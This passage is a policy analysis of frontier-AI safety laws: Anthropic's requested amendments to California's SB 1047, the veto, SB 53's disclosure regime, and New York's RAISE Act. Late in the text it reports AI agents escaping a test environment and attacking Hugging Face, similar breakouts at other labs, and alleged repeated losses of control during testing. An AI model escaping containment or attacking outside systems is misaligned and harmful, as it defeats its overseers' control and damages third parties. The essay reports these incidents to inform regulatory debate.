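Anthropic took a position that the California legislature calls "support if amended", meaning it would support the bill only if legislators made certain changes. In its letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. It wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and agreed that they should have safety plans and be honest about them. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and considered having one a reasonable burden for any company that could afford a $100 million training run.

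Anthropic mainly objected to the state judging the content of these plans before anything had gone wrong. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might enforce precautions that did not work. It wanted companies to write their own plans and learn from one another. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

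Anthropic defended this shared liability by contrasting AI with laptops. A court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

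The letter contained fifteen requests, which the table below compares with the bill that the legislature passed in August. Anthropic presented the first six as major.

| Request | Anthropic's reason | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or ignored plans, false statements about plans, and imminent catastrophic risk | The state might enforce the wrong precautions in a young field | Partly: fines require harm or imminent risk, but court orders do not |
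| Count the quality of a plan when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care | Companies would have a reason to write good plans | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds | The division's mandate was broad and vague | Partly: the division went, but an existing agency took over its guidance and gained binding rules for auditors |
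| Remove uniform pricing | It had nothing to do with catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Federal rules already required them | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | Broad wording could lead to leaks of trade secrets | No |
| Relax the demand for exact, repeatable tests | Early rules could lock in poor methods, and nobody can list every test months ahead | Partly: developers record tests before release instead of before training, still in repeatable detail |
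| Fix wording that could prevent outside testing of an untested model | Developers would face a catch-22 | Yes |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | The bill could work without them | Yes |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence uses, and delete the catch-all harm | Defence is a federal matter, and the catch-all was vague | Mostly no: the catch-all stayed, but duties give way where they conflict with a federal contract |
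| Have developers publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the division | The division would no longer exist | Mostly yes: the attorney general also gets a copy |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | They could reach thousands of firms, even food vendors | Partly: contractors can rely on the developer's reporting process but still may not retaliate |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Smaller companies should be exempt | Partly: $10 million plus a computing threshold |
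| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage | Deletion destroys a very expensive asset | Partly: the bill no longer names deletion, but does not mention secure storage |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | A short deadline distracts people who are dealing with the incident | No |

Legislators granted five of Anthropic's requests fully or almost fully, granted six in part, and refused four. Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said he believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*.

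Anthropic's whistleblower request is hard to reconcile with the rest of its letter. The July bill protected employees who told the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was breaking no law. Anthropic wanted to protect them only if they reported false statements or a breach of the company's plan, though it said it did not mean to limit existing protections in California's Labor Code. But when each company writes its own plan, the most useful warning may come from an employee who thinks the plan is bad, so legislators were right to keep the broader protection.

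Some August changes made the bill stricter. Annual audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, developers would have to publish redacted audit reports, and the attorney general could fine auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found.

### What happened to enforcement before harm

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said the most significant amendment, made at Anthropic's request, allowed the attorney general to sue a company only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The California Legislature's final text left the state with more power than Brookings described.

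Under that text, fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk to public safety. A single injury could qualify, which is far less harm than the mass casualties or $500 million of damage in the definition of critical harm. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, for any violation. The July text had allowed fines for any violation, but court orders only after harm or in imminent danger.

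Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He explained that California judges already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and wrote that the bar for getting one would be "high but reachable when truly necessary". The amendments also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the test in ordinary negligence cases. A court would consider how good the developer's plan was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

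In one respect, the final bill was more lenient than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's list would have let the state act against a developer that published no plan, even before any harm occurred. The final text let the attorney general get a court order against such a developer, but not fine it for the missing plan unless harm or imminent danger followed.

### Anthropic's second letter and the other companies

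On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on Anthropic's behalf (Anthropic, 2024). He placed the amended bill halfway between Anthropic's version and the original, and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei thought the bill's main benefits came from making companies adopt safety plans, tell the truth about them, and bear more liability if the plans were poor. Some companies still had no plan, and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He still had doubts about the new rules for auditors, which he found complex and ambiguous, and about the power to seek injunctions before harm, which he called "a vector for overreach". He also repeated the complaints about cloud customers, whistleblowers and the 72-hour deadline, but expected the burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

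Amodei never directly asked Newsom to sign the bill. The letter offered pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* treated this as support, which is fair only with the qualifier "cautious". In July, Anthropic had promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it requested, but had not committed to a position if they made only some.

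Even so, Anthropic was much friendlier to the bill than most of its competitors. OpenAI opposed it and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Senator Scott Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), which his office issued on the same day as Amodei's letter to Newsom. He said that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" and had itself promised to do safety evaluations like those the bill required. Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the right body to handle catastrophic risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

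Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. According to Campus Technology, opponents mainly argued that the bill would burden smaller developers, drive innovation overseas, and regulate models instead of misuse. The $100 million threshold addresses much of the concern about small developers. The amended bill also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model.

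Open-weight models were a harder case. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open development, asked how a developer could shut down a model that other people had already downloaded. The July definition of a full shutdown was vague on this point, and the final text limited it to models and copies that the developer controlled. But a company such as Meta, which releases its weights, would still have had duties over versions that others had modified for less than $10 million. It had a practical reason to object, beyond any general reluctance to accept rules, because it could not take those versions back.

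xAI was the exception among the large developers. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, reported that its founder, Elon Musk, supported the bill but considered it a "tough call". Musk's support and Anthropic's weaken the claim that AI companies as a group were against the bill, and the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta weakens the rival claim that big AI companies wanted it as a way to keep out competitors.

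Some current and former employees supported the bill more strongly than their companies did. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, criticised its opposition to the bill in an open letter in August. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a statement asking Newsom to sign the bill. Staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed the statement were openly disagreeing with their companies. Amodei had not directly asked Newsom to sign the bill, so the Anthropic staff who signed the statement went further than he had.

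### A poor plan and no accident yet

Suppose a developer publishes a safety plan whose tests are too weak to show whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer follows the plan, hides nothing and releases the model, and so far nobody has misused it.

Under the July bill, the attorney general could seek a fine by arguing that the plan did not give reasonable assurance, but could not get an order for a better plan without also showing an imminent risk. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could do nothing at this stage unless a catastrophe was imminent, since the company would decide what went into its plan. Under the final bill, the attorney general could ask a judge to make the company fix the plan, but could not seek a fine. Mowshowitz reads the final version the same way in *Guide to SB 1047*, saying that people could notice an unreasonable plan and "perhaps"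 the attorney general could go to court to have it fixed. Published audits would make people more likely to notice such a plan.

Anthropic gave several reasons to leave the developer alone at this point. Officials might be wrong about which tests work. The developer knows its own model better and can change its methods faster than the state can change its rules. Knowing that a court would examine its plan after a catastrophe would also give the developer a reason to improve the plan now. Anthropic added that this approach should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril".

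The sceptics are a problem for Anthropic's argument, because liability deters a company only in proportion to the damages it expects to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost a developer $5 billion in damages and has a true probability of 2%. A $20 million safeguard that halves the probability would save the company $50 million in expected damages, so a well-informed company would buy it. A sceptical company that puts the probability at 1 in 5,000 would expect to save only $500,000 and would not buy it, and most of the risk would fall on people outside the company.

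*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, posted on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk, examined Anthropic's requests one by one. It argued that the bill could prevent a catastrophe mainly by letting the attorney general sue over a grossly inadequate plan, though it conceded that the state could also use this power to impose unjustified costs. Under Anthropic's alternative, judges would decide after a disaster whether a plan had been good enough, and the post argued that there was no reason to expect them to do this better than the Frontier Model Division. A court might be harder for industry to capture, but it would not have experts on AI.

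A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that damages cannot deter a company from causing a catastrophe far too large for it to pay for. The commenter compared AI developers with nuclear power plants, which can face penalties for unsafe practices even if no accident follows. The Assembly committee quoted a similar argument from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

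Anthropic's forecasts also make its position harder to defend. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules could make more sense in perhaps two to three, once companies knew what worked. If both estimates were right, dangerous models could arrive before the rules. Anthropic had asked for no new agency, but another commenter on LessWrong argued that a government should start early because it needs years to build a competent one.

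Anthropic's best reply was Amodei's warning that burdensome or illogical rules could politically discredit the whole effort to regulate catastrophic risk. He thought the bill's supporters had recognised this too late. He also admitted that publishing plans would not be enough, because a company could announce very weak practices and suffer only public disapproval. The August letter therefore also called for "harder incentives", such as stronger liability, insurance rules or private regulators.

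For the developer with the weak tests, later liability would not have substituted for enforcement before harm. Liability would have influenced companies that took the danger seriously and could pay for the harm they caused, but the companies most likely to write a poor plan are those that do not take the danger seriously. The July bill was also a weaker remedy than its defenders suggested, because the company in the example could have paid the $10 million fine and kept its plan instead of spending $20 million on the safeguard. The final bill's injunction was better suited to the problem, if a judge would grant one.

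### How safety advocates reacted

Some advocates saw Anthropic's July letter as an attempt to gut the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that preventing enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The comparison overstates SB 1047's power, because the FDA must approve a drug before a company sells it, while the bill did not require California to approve models. But it expresses the advocates' main complaint, that Anthropic wanted the state to wait for a catastrophe before enforcing a bill meant to prevent one.

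The LessWrong writer could not say whether the July bill would do more good than harm, wanted the pricing clause removed, and expected a version with all of Anthropic's changes to do much less of either. The writer would probably still have taken a chance on the Frontier Model Division, reasoning that the possibility of an irrecoverable disaster justifies some risk of bad regulation.

The August amendments divided advocates less than the letter had. Calvin presented them as clarifications and concessions that kept the bill's purpose. Mowshowitz thought some clearly improved the bill and others weakened it to meet objections, but he concluded that it was still "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who had been appalled by the passage about honest sceptics, expected that in practice most companies would comply because their own lawyers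 would scare them into it. The amendments also won over some people outside the campaign, including Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had opposed the bill and now called it very reasonable.

These judgements depended partly on what each person thought could become law. The August text looked like a large loss to people who compared it with having an effective regulator, while those who compared it with existing law saw new duties to write, publish and follow a plan and to pay for an audit.

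### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate passed it by 29 to 9 the next day. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1, so the bill lost support there even as Wiener narrowed it. The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, opposed it.

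Newsom's main stated reason for the veto was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

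The point about size had some merit. The Assembly committee had warned that a model trained with a tenth of the bill's computing threshold might one day cause critical harm, and the fixed $100 million minimum would have excluded dangerous models as training became cheaper. But the veto left both large and small models without these rules. Covering smaller models would also have made the bill harder on the startups and open-source developers its opponents wanted to protect.

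In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these objections while legislators could still change the text. In the same statement, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Industry lobbied hard for a veto, but that does not show how much the lobbying affected Newsom's decision. His stated reasons had little to do with the power to sue before harm occurs, the part of the bill that Anthropic had worked hardest to narrow.

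After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The next year, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed.

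## Targeted transparency: what Anthropic asked for instead

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic described the kind of law it wanted in *The case for targeted regulation*. The paper urged governments to act within eighteen months because AI systems were improving so fast. In one year, the share of real-world programming problems they could solve on a standard test had risen from about 2% to 49%.

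Anthropic wanted companies to publish safety policies like its own Responsible Scaling Policy, along with the results of risk tests on each new generation of models. It also wanted "some mechanism to verify" these statements and some way to push companies towards good policies, because companies that only had to disclose their policies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". A regulator could list the dangers that every policy had to address and leave the details to the companies, set standards for the policies, or act against a company whose policy was obviously worse than the best in the industry. Anthropic did not choose between these options, but it insisted that the rules stay simple and flexible.

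Nine months later, Anthropic proposed a law that kept the disclosure and left out most of the rest.

### The framework of July 2025

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on 7 July, proposed what the company called targeted transparency, rules that would make only the largest developers publish their safety practices and test results. A covered developer would write a "secure development framework", a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks from its models. The plan would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. The developer would publish the plan, with sensitive details removed, and certify that it was following the plan. With each new model, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, results and safeguards.

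Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its plan. Anthropic presented this ban as its protection for whistleblowers, since existing law already protects employees who report illegal conduct. An employee who revealed that the company was ignoring its plan would be protected, but one who thought the plan itself was dangerous would get no new protection, just as under Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047.

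Anthropic suggested covering companies with annual revenue of about $100 million, or with research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year. It offered these figures as examples and asked startups to comment on them. Coverage would also depend on computing power and how well a company's models performed.

The framework would not tell companies which tests to run or which results were good enough. It did not call for outside audits, new liability for accidents or a government power to stop a release. The October post had asked for a way to verify companies' statements, whereas the July framework relied on each company's own certificate and the ban on lying. Anthropic called its proposals "interim steps" for the months or years experts would need to agree on safety standards and testing methods.

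### How Encode and Anthropic came to support the same bill

California soon had a bill that closely resembled this framework. Newsom's working group had published its recommendations in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called the group's approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies should describe the risks and safeguards of their own models, because they know most about them, and outsiders should be able to check those descriptions. The report compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had concealed what they knew about lung cancer.

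According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, these recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but included little on liability. Senator Wiener wrote them into SB 53, which had begun as a bill about whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. The sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group. CAIS's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047 but did not sponsor SB 53. However, Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments on the lobbying arm's behalf, now worked for Encode.

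SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had requested in its July 2024 letter. For Encode, which had received money from Jaan Tallinn, the bill was a retreat from the audits and duty of reasonable care in SB 1047.

They could support SB 53 without agreeing on the ideal law, and they had a reason to, because it was much more likely to become law than the stronger bill, SB 1047. Governor Newsom had rejected SB 1047 and commissioned the recommendations behind SB 53. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer in early September that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign SB 53.

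Some in the industry still objected. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Trade groups complained about paperwork and trade secrets. Calvin said some of the critics would never be satisfied.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the SB 1047 veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

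The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

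A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model may be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

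Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a basic report with each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. But every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. No frontier developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

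The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, lies, hides an incident or breaks its own framework. The state can act before harm occurs, but it can enforce only what the company has promised to do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly committee's chair, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols". The maximum fine is also small, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year. The first fine under SB 1047 could have reached at least $10 million.

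### What legislators removed, and Anthropic's endorsement

The bill was stronger in the summer of 2025. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that legislators had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
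| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors on safety work | Employees responsible for safety risks |
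| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law broader. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The narrower whistleblower clause matters because an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem. That engineer can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but does not get SB 53's protection for warning about a danger that breaks no rule. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, considered the result misleading. The clause is still broader than Anthropic's July framework, which protected only reports of false statements.

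Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the amended text. It praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without such a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The Assembly committee listed no other frontier developer as a supporter.

Anthropic wanted the law to go further in some respects. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. The summer drafts had come closer to meeting the last two requests, since they called for specific testing procedures and let the attorney general redefine who was covered. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

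The public record does not show that Anthropic sought the September cuts, and the new $500 million threshold was five times what the company had suggested. Critics have better grounds to complain that Anthropic endorsed the bill just after legislators had removed the audits, without objecting to their removal. Anthropic had written in 2024 that the public needed a way to verify companies' statements, and the audits would have provided one.

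### A startup with large spending and small revenue

Suppose a startup with no affiliates earned $80 million last year and spent $1.2 billion on research. It has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

The startup's $80 million in revenue is below Anthropic's suggested threshold of $100 million, but its $1.2 billion in research spending is above the suggested $1 billion. Meeting either threshold is enough, so the rules apply if the startup also meets any tests of computing power and performance the law sets.

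Research spending does not matter under SB 53. The startup is a frontier developer because of the computing power it used, but it is not a large frontier developer because $80 million is below the $500 million threshold.

| Duty | Anthropic's July framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | No |
| Publish risk tests and results with a new model | Yes | No, only basic facts about the model |
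| Report critical incidents to the state | Not proposed | Yes |
| Avoid false statements | Yes, about following its plan | Yes, about catastrophic risk |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, if they report false statements | Yes, if they are responsible for safety risks |

SB 53 also gives the state little power to enforce the startup's duties. Its $1 million fine applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not seek it even if the startup broke the law by concealing a critical incident.

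The startup's duties changed several times as legislators rewrote the bill. The 8 July draft covered any developer above the computing threshold, so it would have applied in full to the startup. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test, which would have exempted the startup entirely because the bill did not yet have a lower tier.

Anthropic's spending test makes more sense here because a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers, and its research budget is a better guide than its sales to what it can build. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

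### Do standards go out of date too quickly?

Anthropic argues for disclosure on the grounds that testing methods change within months, so standards fixed in law would go out of date. It also argues that published plans and results let outsiders judge companies in the meantime, and that what outsiders learn will help lawmakers decide whether to pass stricter rules.

Anthropic is probably right that a law requiring particular tests would soon be useless, because a test that only the best models can pass this year may be easy for most models next year. But the dangers change more slowly than the tests. Anthropic was concerned about biological weapons and models acting on their own in both 2024 and 2025. Some precautions, such as protecting model weights or keeping an experimental model off the open internet, do not depend on any particular test.

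A legal standard need not go out of date. The final version of SB 1047 required reasonable care, which a court can judge by the methods available at the time. Anthropic suggested a reasonableness standard in October 2024. An agency could update more detailed rules, as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 recommended.

One reason for Anthropic's wariness of regulators was that officials often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that this argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, weighed heavily on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. It favours waiting, but he paired it with the Collingridge dilemma, which favours acting early because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. By the time of the essay, Anthropic had decided that transparency alone was not enough.

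### Can outsiders judge a company from what it publishes?

Under SB 53, the attorney general could not make the developer from the SB 1047 dispute improve its weak tests, because it follows its published plan and makes no false statements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

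The law may even discourage good plans. A company that promises to run a demanding test before every release risks a fine if it skips the test once, but promising to test "as appropriate" carries little risk. Anthropic's own response to the law raises this problem. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law. Anthropic can therefore revise the voluntary policy freely. California may also be unable to fine Anthropic for breaking promises that appear only in that policy, although the law defines a framework broadly enough for a lawyer to argue otherwise.

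Outsiders must also find out whether a company is keeping its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check. The state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI quoted Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

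An early dispute over compliance showed both the value and the limits of published plans. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that its safety report for the model had clarified when the safeguards were necessary.

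The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. SB 53 gave the accusation legal force by making it illegal for a company to break its published framework. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence itself, and it interpreted that sentence in a document released with the model. An auditor could have asked for internal records and tested the claim. Without an auditor, it is hard for outsiders to prove that a company violated a vague framework.

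Disclosure has some benefits even if a company's safety framework is imperfect. The company can weaken the framework, but it has to do so publicly and give its reasons. Transformer also pointed out that published policies could help victims in lawsuits, because a judge could compare a company's precautions with the industry's usual ones. This would help only after an accident, and it would help more if most companies had good policies.

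### Did disclosure lead to stricter rules?

The last premise is the most important for people who regard transparency as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) defended SB 53 by arguing that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad policies and those who wait may leave the public unprotected, so a law that produces evidence helps them choose. It called SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last. Its authors know the law well, but they are also close to the dispute. Cuéllar had co-led the working group behind the law and has since joined Anthropic, and two other authors now work at Coefficient Giving.

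The argument faced a test in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), but the company did so voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

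The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain this gap. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm has to result from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls counts only if it materially increases such a risk. The July 2025 draft used a broader definition that included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and it might well have covered the attack. Legislators narrowed the definition to incidents that caused serious harm, and so lost reports of less serious incidents that could have warned them of worse ones.

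In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for attempts to breach another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. Constantin described OpenAI as the first major lab to ask for changes to the law. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might reflect a real wish to prevent a catastrophe but might also create an obstacle for competitors.

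In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). By 18 November the state was announcing its next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

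California moved towards stricter rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect, as supporters of transparency had hoped. But the immediate cause was a series of alarming incidents, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the most prominent one. The law may still have helped through the confidential reports that companies send the state. Outsiders cannot yet judge how much the state has learned from those reports, because the first official summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 1 January 2027.

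California also used older laws against OpenAI. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit in November that accused the company of misleading and endangering the public. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. These let the state seek court orders as well as money, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

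According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened, and had failed to follow its internal policies. The company allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI for those details, and says the company mostly replied with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the allegations are true, a state with a transparency law still had trouble finding out how often a leading developer had lost control of its models.

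## Who is covered and how large the fines are: New York and Illinois

Encode and Anthropic both backed California's disclosure bill, SB 53, but they disagreed about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. The RAISE Act was also mainly a disclosure bill, but it covered some companies that SB 53 later left out, and its maximum fine for a first violation was ten times SB 53's.

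### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that AI companies had not lived up to the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He had sent the leading companies a draft months before introducing the bill, and some replied in detail.

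The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The term also included models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. A company that only distilled models would therefore stay outside the law until its total spending on computing power to train them passed $100 million.

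A covered developer had to write a safety plan before releasing a model, publish the plan with sensitive details removed, and show the attorney general a nearly complete copy on request. The plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human involvement. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

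The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The wording does not mention the developer's own tests, so the attorney general could have argued that a release was unreasonably dangerous even if those tests had found nothing wrong. Transformer described the provision more narrowly, as a way to make companies act on their own test results.

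The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could seek a fine or a court order for any violation, without showing harm. Encode argued that RAISE took account of the complaints about SB 1047, since it created no new regulator and placed no duties on cloud companies. But Anthropic's main complaint in 2024 had been about enforcement before harm, and on this RAISE was tougher than the final SB 1047, which allowed fines only after harm or when danger was imminent. For example, if a developer had published a plan with weak tests for biological weapons, New York could have sought both a fine and an order to fix the plan.

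The bill did not require outside audits. The New York State Senate's first version, from March 2025, had included audit reports and employee protections, but legislators removed both before the final vote. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, dates the removal of the audits to negotiations after the bill passed, but the June text already had no audit requirement.

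### Jack Clark's objections

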